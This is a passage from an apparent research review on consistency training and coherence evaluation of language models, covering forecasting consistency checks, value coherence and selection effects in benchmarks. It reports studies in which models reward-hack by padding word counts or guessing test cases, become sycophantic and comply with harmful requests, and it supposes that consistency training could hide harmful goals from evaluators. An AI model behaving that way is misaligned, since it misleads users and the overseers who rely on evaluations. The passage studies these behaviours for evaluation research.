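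Sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points with the control, whereas four of the five answer-generating methods raised it. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selecting answers causes the rise. But sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, close to the 25% for consistency training. Unlike several of the other methods, the control also doesn't sample its answers at random, so it differs from them in more than selection.

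Multi-View Consistency offers the fairest comparison because, like the control, it picks the most probable words. It differs mainly in discarding answers that the other formats don't support. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. This is only weak evidence (p = 0.042) because Africa and Mani made several such comparisons.

Other results are harder to explain by selection. Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding had the largest rises of the five, but neither chooses between several answers. Africa and Mani also prove that picking the highest-scoring answer increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned. When they measured this relationship for sycophancy, they found almost none. Their experiments therefore show that the effect exists but don't establish its cause.

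Sycophancy also rose slightly, by an average of 1.5 points, when a separately trained reward model picked the best of several answers. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Developers commonly select training answers this way, so the risk may not be specific to optimising for consistency.

### Stable and unstable misbehaviour

Africa and Mani's general explanation is that consistency training strengthens a model's reliable behaviours and weakens its erratic ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of confirming the answer and praising the user. The reward-hacking models used many different tricks, such as repeating a question to increase a word count or guessing the test cases. Africa and Mani found that the training answers produced by a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

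The 70-billion-parameter models partly fit this explanation. Reward hacking didn't fall in any of their ten runs, and it rose by an average of 23 points. Larger models may cheat more systematically, which would make the behaviour stable enough for consistency training to reinforce. But emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by an average of 22.2 points, and there was only one seed per model. If the effect depends on stability, developers can't assume that a method that reduced a bad behaviour in a small model will do the same in a large one.

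The sycophancy results seem to contradict *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025), which introduced ACT. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used normally aligned models, which usually answered the neutral prompts well, so training led them to give similarly good answers to the biased prompts. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, and they say these models' answers to the neutral prompts often contained the same misbehaviour.

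This fits the argument that consistency training depends on the quality of the answers it copies, but it doesn't fully explain the sycophancy results. In the published example, the neutral prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. The apparent loss of general ability under BCT and ACT might explain part of the rise, because a model that can no longer do the calculation can't correct the user.

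The models also complied more with harmful requests after consistency training. Africa and Mani measured this with StrongREJECT, which scores how far a model complies with such requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. They don't report this result for the control, so any further fine-tuning might have had the same effect. Still, a developer who measured only reward hacking would have seen an improvement and missed this change.

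### Contradictions as a warning sign

Misaligned models often contradict themselves, which can help an evaluator notice that something is wrong. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions 20 times each. A model can reasonably vary its answers when the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference, so they chose short, clear questions with high stakes or an obvious answer. For example, they asked whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and they asked the model to describe itself.

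Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, then sorted the 20 answers into groups so that no single speaker could sincerely hold answers from different groups. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if all the answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions.

The 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data scored 0.10 to 0.85 higher. The worst one described, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. Another model, trained on details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, sometimes claimed to be Hitler, but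 it was just as likely to name him when a user asked "Who am I?"

A loss of ability doesn't fully explain the contradictions. The two most incoherent models had become worse at school maths, dropping from 94% to 78% and 74%, but most of the others had not. However, the questions may favour mainstream models, because the answers the researchers consider clear-cut are often the ones developers train those models to give. Twenty samples can also miss rare contradictions.

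These findings affect how to read Africa and Mani's results, because their models came from similar narrow fine-tuning. Some of the misbehaviour that consistency training suppressed may have been unstable because the fine-tuning was crude. Graham and colleagues restored normal coherence in two models with a political slant by mixing innocuous examples into the training data, though they tried this only a few times. Misalignment that develops during ordinary training might be more stable and harder to remove.

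Training for consistency might also remove the contradictions without removing their cause. This is an inference, since neither team trained such a model for consistency and then resampled it. Suppose a model describes harmful goals in 12 of 20 answers and denies having any in the other 8. Its entropy is 0.67, which would alert an evaluator. A majority-vote reward could push it to describe harmful goals in all 20 answers, which would reduce its entropy to 0. If most of the answers had been denials, the entropy would also fall to 0, but the model might still act on those goals in situations that the training didn't cover.

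Africa and Mani's results on emergent misalignment give some reason for optimism because the rate of harmful answers usually fell, though mostly in milder cases. Their judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it matched human values. In the runs they reanalysed, the share of answers rated below 40 fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points, while the share rated below 20 fell by only 1.6. Africa and Mani suggest that the training removes unstable misbehaviour and leaves more entrenched misbehaviour relatively intact.

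## Passing the checks that are tested and failing the rest

An evaluator can test only a small sample of the rules that coherent answers obey. Three unrelated events can be combined into 256 logically distinct yes/no questions, and four into 65,536, not counting reworded questions or ones with added conditions. A model that passes all fifty checks in JevBench may give coherent answers in general, or it may have learned only what those fifty require.

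Training on a consistency check can teach a model the check's wording instead of the rule behind it. Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs like "Is the incident over?" and "Is it false that the incident is over?" The model can learn to subtract its usual answer from 1 whenever it sees the words "Is it false that". It will then pass every test that uses that template, but may still contradict itself when someone asks "Is the incident still going on?" In JevBench, models already do much worse on template negations than on negations phrased like that last question.

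If a model sees both questions at once, it can get the second answer by subtracting the first from 1. After answering 0.80 it answers 0.20, and after answering 0.30 it would answer 0.70. Both pairs pass the check, whatever the text contains.

A developer can also correct the answers afterwards without changing the model, for instance by replacing 0.80 and 0.25 with 0.775 and 0.225. The corrected pair obeys the negation rule, but the answers can still break rules that the developer didn't include in the correction.

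### Prompting GPT-4 for one rule

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether an improvement on one check carries over to others. If it did, developers would have more reason to trust a consistency score, because they can only train against a finite number of checks. The experiment used prompting as a stand-in for training, since prompting takes fewer resources.

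They told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to begin each forecast by writing down the opposite question and then answer both together. When the evaluator later asked the opposite question separately, the model would ideally reconstruct the same pair and reason about it the same way. The table gives the share of tests in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Tests | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5-turbo, before | GPT-3.5-turbo, after |
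|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 10.9% | 2.9% | 52.6% | 37.1% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 12.5% | 17.3% | 30.8% | 41.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 58.8% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 51.0% |

(Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A).)

The prompt helped with negation but made both models worse at giving the same forecast for differently worded questions. On Bayes' rule, the two models' results moved in opposite directions. The samples are small, and each of GPT-4's two increases in failure rate comes from only five additional failures. Fluri and colleagues described the result as a small bit of evidence that consistency on one check doesn't necessarily carry over to others. They also had the models convert each question to a standard wording first, but this didn't clearly improve results even on the paraphrase check.

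### Measuring violations by arbitrage

A larger study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested ten rules. To measure all the violations in the same unit, it used the profit of an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices without risk.

The forecaster's probabilities serve as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, a program that changes its price for an event as people trade. A trader who moves the price from q to p gains ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. The arbitrageur chooses new prices so that the total gain in the worst outcome is as large as possible, and that gain is the violation. (The sure-loss magnitude also measures a guaranteed profit, but it keeps the prices fixed and limits the stake.)

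For the refund pair, the arbitrageur moves 0.80 to 0.776 and 0.25 to 0.224. If the customer wants a refund, the first trade loses 0.0305 and the second gains 0.0341, for a profit of 0.0036. If the customer doesn't, the profit is the same. For any question and its negation, with probabilities p and q, the violation is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

A forecaster fails a test if the violation is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the violation when two answers that should add up to 1 are 0.50 and 0.60. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.10, but their violation is 0.057 because this measure, like the Kullback–Leibler distance, penalises the same error more heavily near 0 and 1.

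Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure, the *frequentist* one, which divides the gap by the error expected from a forecaster who estimates each probability from a limited number of random samples.

### Consistency and forecasting error

Both measures correlated with the forecasters' later Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues asked language models about events that happened before the study but too recently to appear in the models' training data. Some questions came from forecasting websites, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with larger arbitrage violations made larger errors.

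| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten checks together were 0.85 and 0.66.

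The choice of checks therefore matters a great deal. An index of only negation tests would have given higher scores to the better forecasters on one set of questions and to the worse ones on the other. The check on conditional probabilities was much better at identifying good forecasters, perhaps because passing it requires some idea of how two events are connected.

These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with a different prompt. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship. Error rates on the general-knowledge test MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Consistency correlated slightly more strongly, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

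### Repairing forecasts one rule at a time

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related questions and gets the original model's forecast for each. It then calculates the arbitrageur's prices and returns the price for the original question as its forecast.

ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it uses. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two answers and returns about 0.55 for the original question. When someone asks the first paraphrase, it combines the second and third answers and returns about 0.65, so the gap between the question and its paraphrase is still 0.10. Repeating the procedure on its own output brings in more wordings each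 time and usually narrows the gap.

The table shows the results of four rounds of repair on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for the news questions. Under the expected-evidence rule, the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities if another event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule | Average over all ten checks | Checks that got worse | Brier score |
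|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 5 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 1 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 4 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the rule it targeted. But repairing negation roughly doubled the violations on conditional probabilities, from 0.062 to 0.131, and raised those on "A and B" from 0.006 to 0.035. The forecasts also became less accurate.

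Fixing violations of one rule can break another. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.60 to both A and "not A", 0.50 to "A and B", and 0.30 to "not both A and B". Both pairs break the negation rule, but the model correctly rates "A and B" as less likely than A. Repairing each pair moves A to 0.50 and "A and B" to 0.60. Both pairs now satisfy the negation rule, but the model rates "A and B" as more likely than A.

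Paleka and colleagues concluded that the repairs didn't reliably improve accuracy or the checks they hadn't targeted. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging, because two of the four repairs improved the Brier score and most or all of the checks. Logic may not be the reason, since the paraphrase repair averages the model's answers to several wordings of a question, and averaging several guesses tends to reduce error anyway. The negation repair also averages two estimates, but one of them comes from a negated question. If GPT-4o-mini is worse at negated questions, the repair would pull its better answer towards its worse one.

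Nobody knows what repairing all ten rules together would do. Repairing them all would take 49 calls to the model for each question, and Paleka and colleagues estimated that four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

### Training on a consistency penalty

Newer work trains a model to reconcile its forecasts instead of applying a formula. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, began with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. For each question, a second model wrote related ones of three kinds:

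- the opposite of the question
- alternatives of which exactly one must happen
- a chain of stronger and weaker claims, such as winning an election by at least 5% or by at least 1%

GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately and explained its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the whole set of forecasts and explanations and revise each probability. The training loss gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score, violations of the three kinds of rule, and the distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

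On 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release, violations fell by 82% to 90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. This shows that consistency and accuracy can improve together. However, the training also rewarded accuracy directly, so the improvement in accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the penalty for inconsistency. Without GPT-5.1's explanations, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Much of the smaller model's improvement in accuracy seems to have come from using the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts.

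Yuan and colleagues also compared other methods. In the table, a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of "probabilities add up to 1" | Violations in chains of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

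The last two methods would tie for first if ranked by consistency alone, although one of them made the forecasts worse. The trained model would come third, despite being the most accurate. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question also improved both consistency and accuracy without using any rule, which fits the explanation above for the paraphrase repair.

The theorem of Predd and colleagues applies to the third method, but it guarantees an improvement only in the total error over all the related questions, so the correction can still make the answer to one of them worse. If the customer in the refund example did want a refund, correcting 0.80 to 0.775 raises the squared error on that question from 0.040 to 0.051. Yuan and colleagues didn't observe outcomes for the generated questions, so they could score only the original ones and had no guarantee of an improvement.

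Their headline results cover the same three kinds of rule that the training penalised, so they show that the model learned those rules for new events, but not whether, for example, its conditional probabilities also became more consistent. The method also needs someone to supply the related questions. A user who asks about a single event gets no benefit unless the system first generates those questions.

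*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) measured a Qwen3-8B model trained to forecast on all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Reinforcement learning lowered the model's arbitrage violations by 15% overall and by 75% on the "A and B" check. But it raised violations of the negation rule by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063, an increase that the overall figure doesn't show.

### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

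A set of answers can also pass every check on small groups of answers and still be inconsistent as a whole. This often matters when several AI components share a task and each sees only part of it.

Suppose three components monitor an online shop. Each one estimates how two of three problems occur together:

| Component | Problems it considers | Its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database down, payments failing | 50% both, 50% neither |
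| 2 | Payments failing, logins failing | 50% both, 50% neither |
| 3 | Database down, logins failing | 50% only the database, 50% only the logins |

Each component's probabilities add up to 1, and any two components give the problem they share the same 50% chance. Yet no situation fits all three. If the database is down, component 1 implies that payments are failing, and component 2 then implies that logins are failing too, but component 3 rules that out. If the database is working, the same reasoning also leads to a contradiction. *Global Coherence* (2026) calls this *non-realizability*, which means the pieces match wherever they overlap but no possible world contains them all.

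The same thing can happen with a single model if an index compares only a few of its answers at a time. The model could give the three estimates in three separate tests, and checks within each test, or on the overlaps between tests, would find nothing wrong. A test that included all three estimates would reveal the contradiction.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measures how often this kind of failure occurs. In its simplest example, one component gives the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election and another gives the Democrats 60%. Neither contradicts itself, but together the probabilities add up to at least 120%. Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole only if no rule connects questions in different components.

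He had four language models answer sets of related forecasting questions and corrected each model's answers so that they were exactly coherent. He then assigned each question at random to one of the four models and combined the answers, so any violation came from the mixing. In 1,876 combinations, violations appeared in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome must happen, 66% of negation sets, 43% of "A or B" sets and 33% of "A and B" sets.

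More capable models reduced the size of the violations more than their frequency. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other large models, 97.8% of the sets with exactly one true outcome still had a violation, but the average distance to the nearest coherent probabilities fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Only 43% of the distances exceeded 0.05.

The models' differing opinions explain part of this. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the type of rule. Most of his experiments simulate a system by assigning questions at random, and real systems may assign them more sensibly. In a test with 20 sets of questions, a language model chose which component should answer each question. This reduced the average distance from 0.231 to 0.113, but violations remained in all 20 sets.

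Components can do better if they know about each other's questions. In another experiment on the same 20 sets, Kotawala showed each model all the possible outcomes, the rule that their probabilities add up to 1, and the other models' earlier answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. He introduced the rule and the other answers together, so it is unclear which helped more.

### Do language models have coherent values?

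A dispute about language models' values shows that how coherent a model appears can also depend on which variations an evaluator tries. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They found that the choices were stable and mostly transitive, that a utility function could represent them, and that larger, more capable models were more coherent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model really values something, its preferences should extend to new cases. If it prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+ instead, its preferences form a cycle.

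To test this, Ajayi and colleagues turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements into "ladders" with seven steps. In one ladder, the original statement is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step describes a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest the most intense happiness of the person's life. Each model compared every step 20 times with each of 30 unrelated statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. A ladder passes against a given statement only if the model never chooses a higher step over that statement less often than it chooses a lower one.

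According to MINT Lab's slide presentation *Incoherent Values?*, models ranked the steps within a ladder with an average accuracy of 97.3%, but their rankings against unrelated statements passed only 59.5% of the time on average. The second average covers 16 combinations of model and setting, with pass rates ranging from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores didn't rise steadily with size. The table shows three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

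| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Defenders of the earlier result could reply that this test is very strict, because a single small dip fails a ladder even if the model's choices otherwise rise as expected. With 20 independent trials per step, a model with true preferences of 50% and 55% at two neighbouring steps would show a dip between them nearly a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues limited this noise by setting the temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers more alike, and also used two measures of the overall trend. Even so, a model with strong preferences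 will tend to have fewer dips than one with nearly even preferences, for reasons that have little to do with coherence.

The steps of a ladder might also differ in more than degree. For example, someone could reasonably prefer mild happiness to overwhelming happiness. Ajayi and colleagues tried to rule this out by having another language model, GPT-5.5, check 146 ladders and keeping only the 100 that passed. Flawed ladders are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, though a language model's judgement of what is "better" may not settle every case.

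A model can also get a perfect score on this test without having any values. If it always chooses the first option, it picks the ladder statement exactly half the time at every step, because the evaluators reverse the order in half the trials. That rate never falls from one step to the next, so the model scores 100%. Evaluators could detect this from the comparisons within ladders, where the model would be only 50% accurate.

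Both findings can be true, because models' preferences over a fixed list of statements may become more orderly as the models get larger, while small changes to those statements still disrupt them. Neither result suggests that a developer tuned a model to the test. Mazeika and colleagues' findings don't show that larger models are coherent in situations outside the list, and a low ladder score doesn't show that a model has no stable preferences.

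A third kind of test gives a different ranking again. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) asked models to explain why they believed one side of a public controversy and, in a separate prompt, why they believed the other. A model scores well if it expresses the same view both times. Four Claude models scored between 55 and 69 out of 100, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 26.9 and the newer GPT-5 chat model scored 19.5.

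Whether a high score is desirable depends on what one wants a model to do with such a prompt. Gupta and colleagues count two refusals as full agreement, so a model could score 100 by refusing to discuss anything. A model that wrote a persuasive essay for whichever side the user requested would score close to 0, although a student preparing for a debate might want that.

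## Choosing and reporting the version with the best score

A coherence score can rise even if nobody trains a model on it. Developers save many versions of a model, try different prompts and settings, and then choose which version to release and which result to publish. Picking the highest score from a few versions is mostly harmless, though it makes the published score too high. A much wider search can select a version that is worse than average.

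### Twenty equally good versions

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would average 75 over many tests. On any one test, luck shifts each version's score, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version scores about 75 + 1.87 × 2 = 78.7. Its expected score on a new test is still 75.

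The size of this effect depends on how noisy the test is. Feng reports that the 95% intervals on the short version of JevBench are 4.4 points wide on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1. On the full version they are 1.7 points wide, for a standard deviation of about 0.4.

| Equally good versions tried | Expected best score, noise of 2 points | Noise of the short JevBench | Noise of the full JevBench |
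|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 75.8 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 76.1 |
| 1,000 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 76.4 |

A lucky 2.1 points on the short version would move the model in seventh place up to fourth.

These figures are probably too high for a real search, because all the versions answer the same tests. An easy set of cases raises every version's score but doesn't help the developer's pick beat the others. In Feng's comparison of the top two models, the interval for the difference between their scores is 4.1 points wide. It would be about 5.0 points wide if their luck were unrelated, so the two models share some of their luck. Versions of a single model presumably share more.

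Rerunning the same version wouldn't help with most of these models, since all 22 that Feng hosted (including one he couldn't score) gave identical answers to repeated requests. But with a chatbot that samples its answers, a developer could rerun the test and keep the best result.

If the versions differ in quality, picking the top score does some good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves that, when quality and noise both follow bell curves, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by

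variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the 20 versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the multiplier is 1/5. On average, the winner scores about 79.2, but its true score is only about 75.8. Picking the winner improves real quality by 0.8 points, and the other 3.3 points of the apparent gain are luck.

### What a developer can vary

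Feng ran each model with the settings its developers had released and added no instructions or examples of his own. He notes that the results don't reflect the best configuration a model could have, so a developer who ran JevBench independently would have plenty to try:

- **Prompt:** a new prompt alone was enough to reduce GPT-4's failures on negation in Fluri and colleagues' experiment.
- **Temperature:** some JevBench models use a separate temperature for each type of question. With three types and ten possible values for each, there are 1,000 combinations.
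- **Role:** Andrews recommends testing a model in one fixed role, but a developer could try several and report the most consistent one.
- **Questions per request:** sending Bespoke-Nimble-9B one question at a time would stop the other questions in a request from affecting its answers. If its other scores stayed the same, its total would rise from 69.2 to 75.6.

The last change would be a real improvement if the product also answered customers' questions one at a time, though that would probably cost more to run. If the developer used it only for the benchmark, the score would apply to a version that customers can't buy.

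A developer can also change how the answers are scored without changing the answers. The table shows how much some models' scores would rise, based on Feng's results at other tolerances and his scores for each dimension.

| Change to the scoring | Model that benefits | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.15 instead of 0.05 | JevAny-Gemma-4B | 2 | 1 |
| Tolerance of 0.2 instead of 0.05 | Jebadiah 9B | 7 | 1 |
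| Leave out the probability-measure dimension | Von 1.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Leave out the batch-independence dimension | Bespoke-Nimble-9B | 15 | 9 |
| Give all fifty checks the same weight | Bespoke-Nimble-9B | 15 | 8 |

Three developers could therefore each claim first place by choosing a different tolerance. Changing the weights has less effect on the top of the ranking. Open-Jev-9B stayed first when Feng weighted all the checks equally and when he left out any one dimension.

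### What a wider search does

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured in 2022 how true quality changes as the search for a high score gets wider. The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and the researchers had to measure true quality many thousands of times. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then trained smaller reward models on its outputs and used them as proxies.

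In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers to a question and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far this moves the output from the model's usual answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They wrote d for the square root of this divergence and found that the average true score follows

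R = d(α − βd)

The model's ordinary answers have a true score of 0 by convention. The constant α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the gains are lost. Setting the derivative to zero shows that true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). At twice that distance, R is back to 0, so the selected answers are no better than the model's ordinary ones.

For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

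| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose this formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One of their questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a true score of −0.34. Results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely. For example, with 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes that had a true score of 0.55.

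When the researchers trained the model on the proxy with reinforcement learning, the curve had a different shape:

R = d(α − β ln d)

This peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The constants differ from those for best-of-n. The two distances aren't comparable either, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same gain. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-n at first but eventually reached a higher peak.

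Best-of-n over-optimises slowly, since sampling ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 to the divergence. In training, each step builds on the previous one, so the model keeps moving away from its starting point. Penalising that movement didn't improve the true score at a given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

Replacing the proxy along the way might help more. Suppose the developer trains in k rounds, with a new proxy for each round, and each round covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same, the true score is

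R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain over a single round is βd ln k. The researchers derived this from their formula but didn't test it. The gain leaves α unchanged, so it wouldn't reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

These curves apply to coherence scores only by analogy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, apparently because they had learned to match the large reward model's outputs more reliably. A coherence index is a fixed formula, so it can't improve in this way, and the uninformative answerer would still score 89.4 however many tests of the same kind Feng added.

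### Why rare, large errors matter

If the noise in a score follows a bell curve, a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if most of its lead is due to luck, so this kind of noise can't explain why true quality eventually falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are.

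In one model, the measure is the true goal plus an independent error, and only the options with the highest measured scores are kept. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, stricter selection keeps improving how well the chosen options meet the true goal. The correlation between measure and goal among those options fades, but extremely slowly.

The result is worse if the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, which makes large errors more common. The goal then rises to a plateau, which is at about 0.9 when the average error is 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, because further selection is useless but does no harm.

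In the *strong* version, the value of the goal rises at first as selection increases, then falls back to the average of the unselected options. This happens if the error follows a power law, meaning that doubling an error's size divides its probability by a fixed number.

The fall occurs because a worse version needs a larger error to reach a high score. When errors follow a power law, those above a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose this excess averages a third of the threshold, and the developer keeps only versions that score at least 2. A version with a true quality of 0.8 needs an error of at least 1.2 to pass, so its error averages 1.6 and its score 2.4. A version with a true quality of 0.2 needs an error of at least 1.8, so its error averages 2.4 and its score 2.6. Among the versions that pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on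 average.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a developer should be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That share is almost half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Picking the best of 20 versions, or the top 5%, would require a correlation of about 0.999. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state the limit for a different type of correlation than the 0.64 between coherence and accuracy in JevBench, but at 0.64 it would rule out any selection.

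This is a pessimistic case. If very high quality is more common than very large errors, the measure becomes *more* reliable among the highest scores.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error has nothing to do with the goal. They distinguish four outcomes as selection becomes stricter:

| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal among the top scores | Average goal |
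|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign, whether or not the two are correlated. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If the developer keeps only scores above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

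m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the threshold adds 0.8 points to the goal. It adds 0.71 points if better versions tend to have larger errors (c = 1), and a full point if worse versions do (c = −1). In the last case, a version needs enough real quality to make up for the lower error that comes with it.

If the condition on the variances doesn't hold, selection can lower the goal. For example, the formula gives −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. Something like this could happen to a coherence index if the versions differed little in judgement but a lot in how much they hedged. But the score and the goal would then be negatively correlated among all the versions before any selection, and a developer who also measured accuracy or the Brier score could notice this.

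Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example is strong. The error follows a power law, and options with a low goal tend to have the largest errors. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 or 8, depending on the power law. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when very large errors are less common, because here an error of a given size then goes with an even lower goal.

A coherence index stops at 100, so its errors can't be unlimited, but a few large errors pose a similar risk. Suppose a search produces mostly sound versions, which score around 75 with a noise of 2 points, but 1% of the versions have such flat probabilities that they score about 89. If the developer tries 20 versions, there is an 18% chance that at least one is flat, and a flat version will almost certainly get the best score. With 200 versions, the chance rises to 87%, so a developer who tries more versions is more likely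 to release a worse model.

### What has happened on other benchmarks

Feng reports no case of a developer gaming JevBench, a new benchmark. The available examples come from benchmarks of other abilities and involve several problems.

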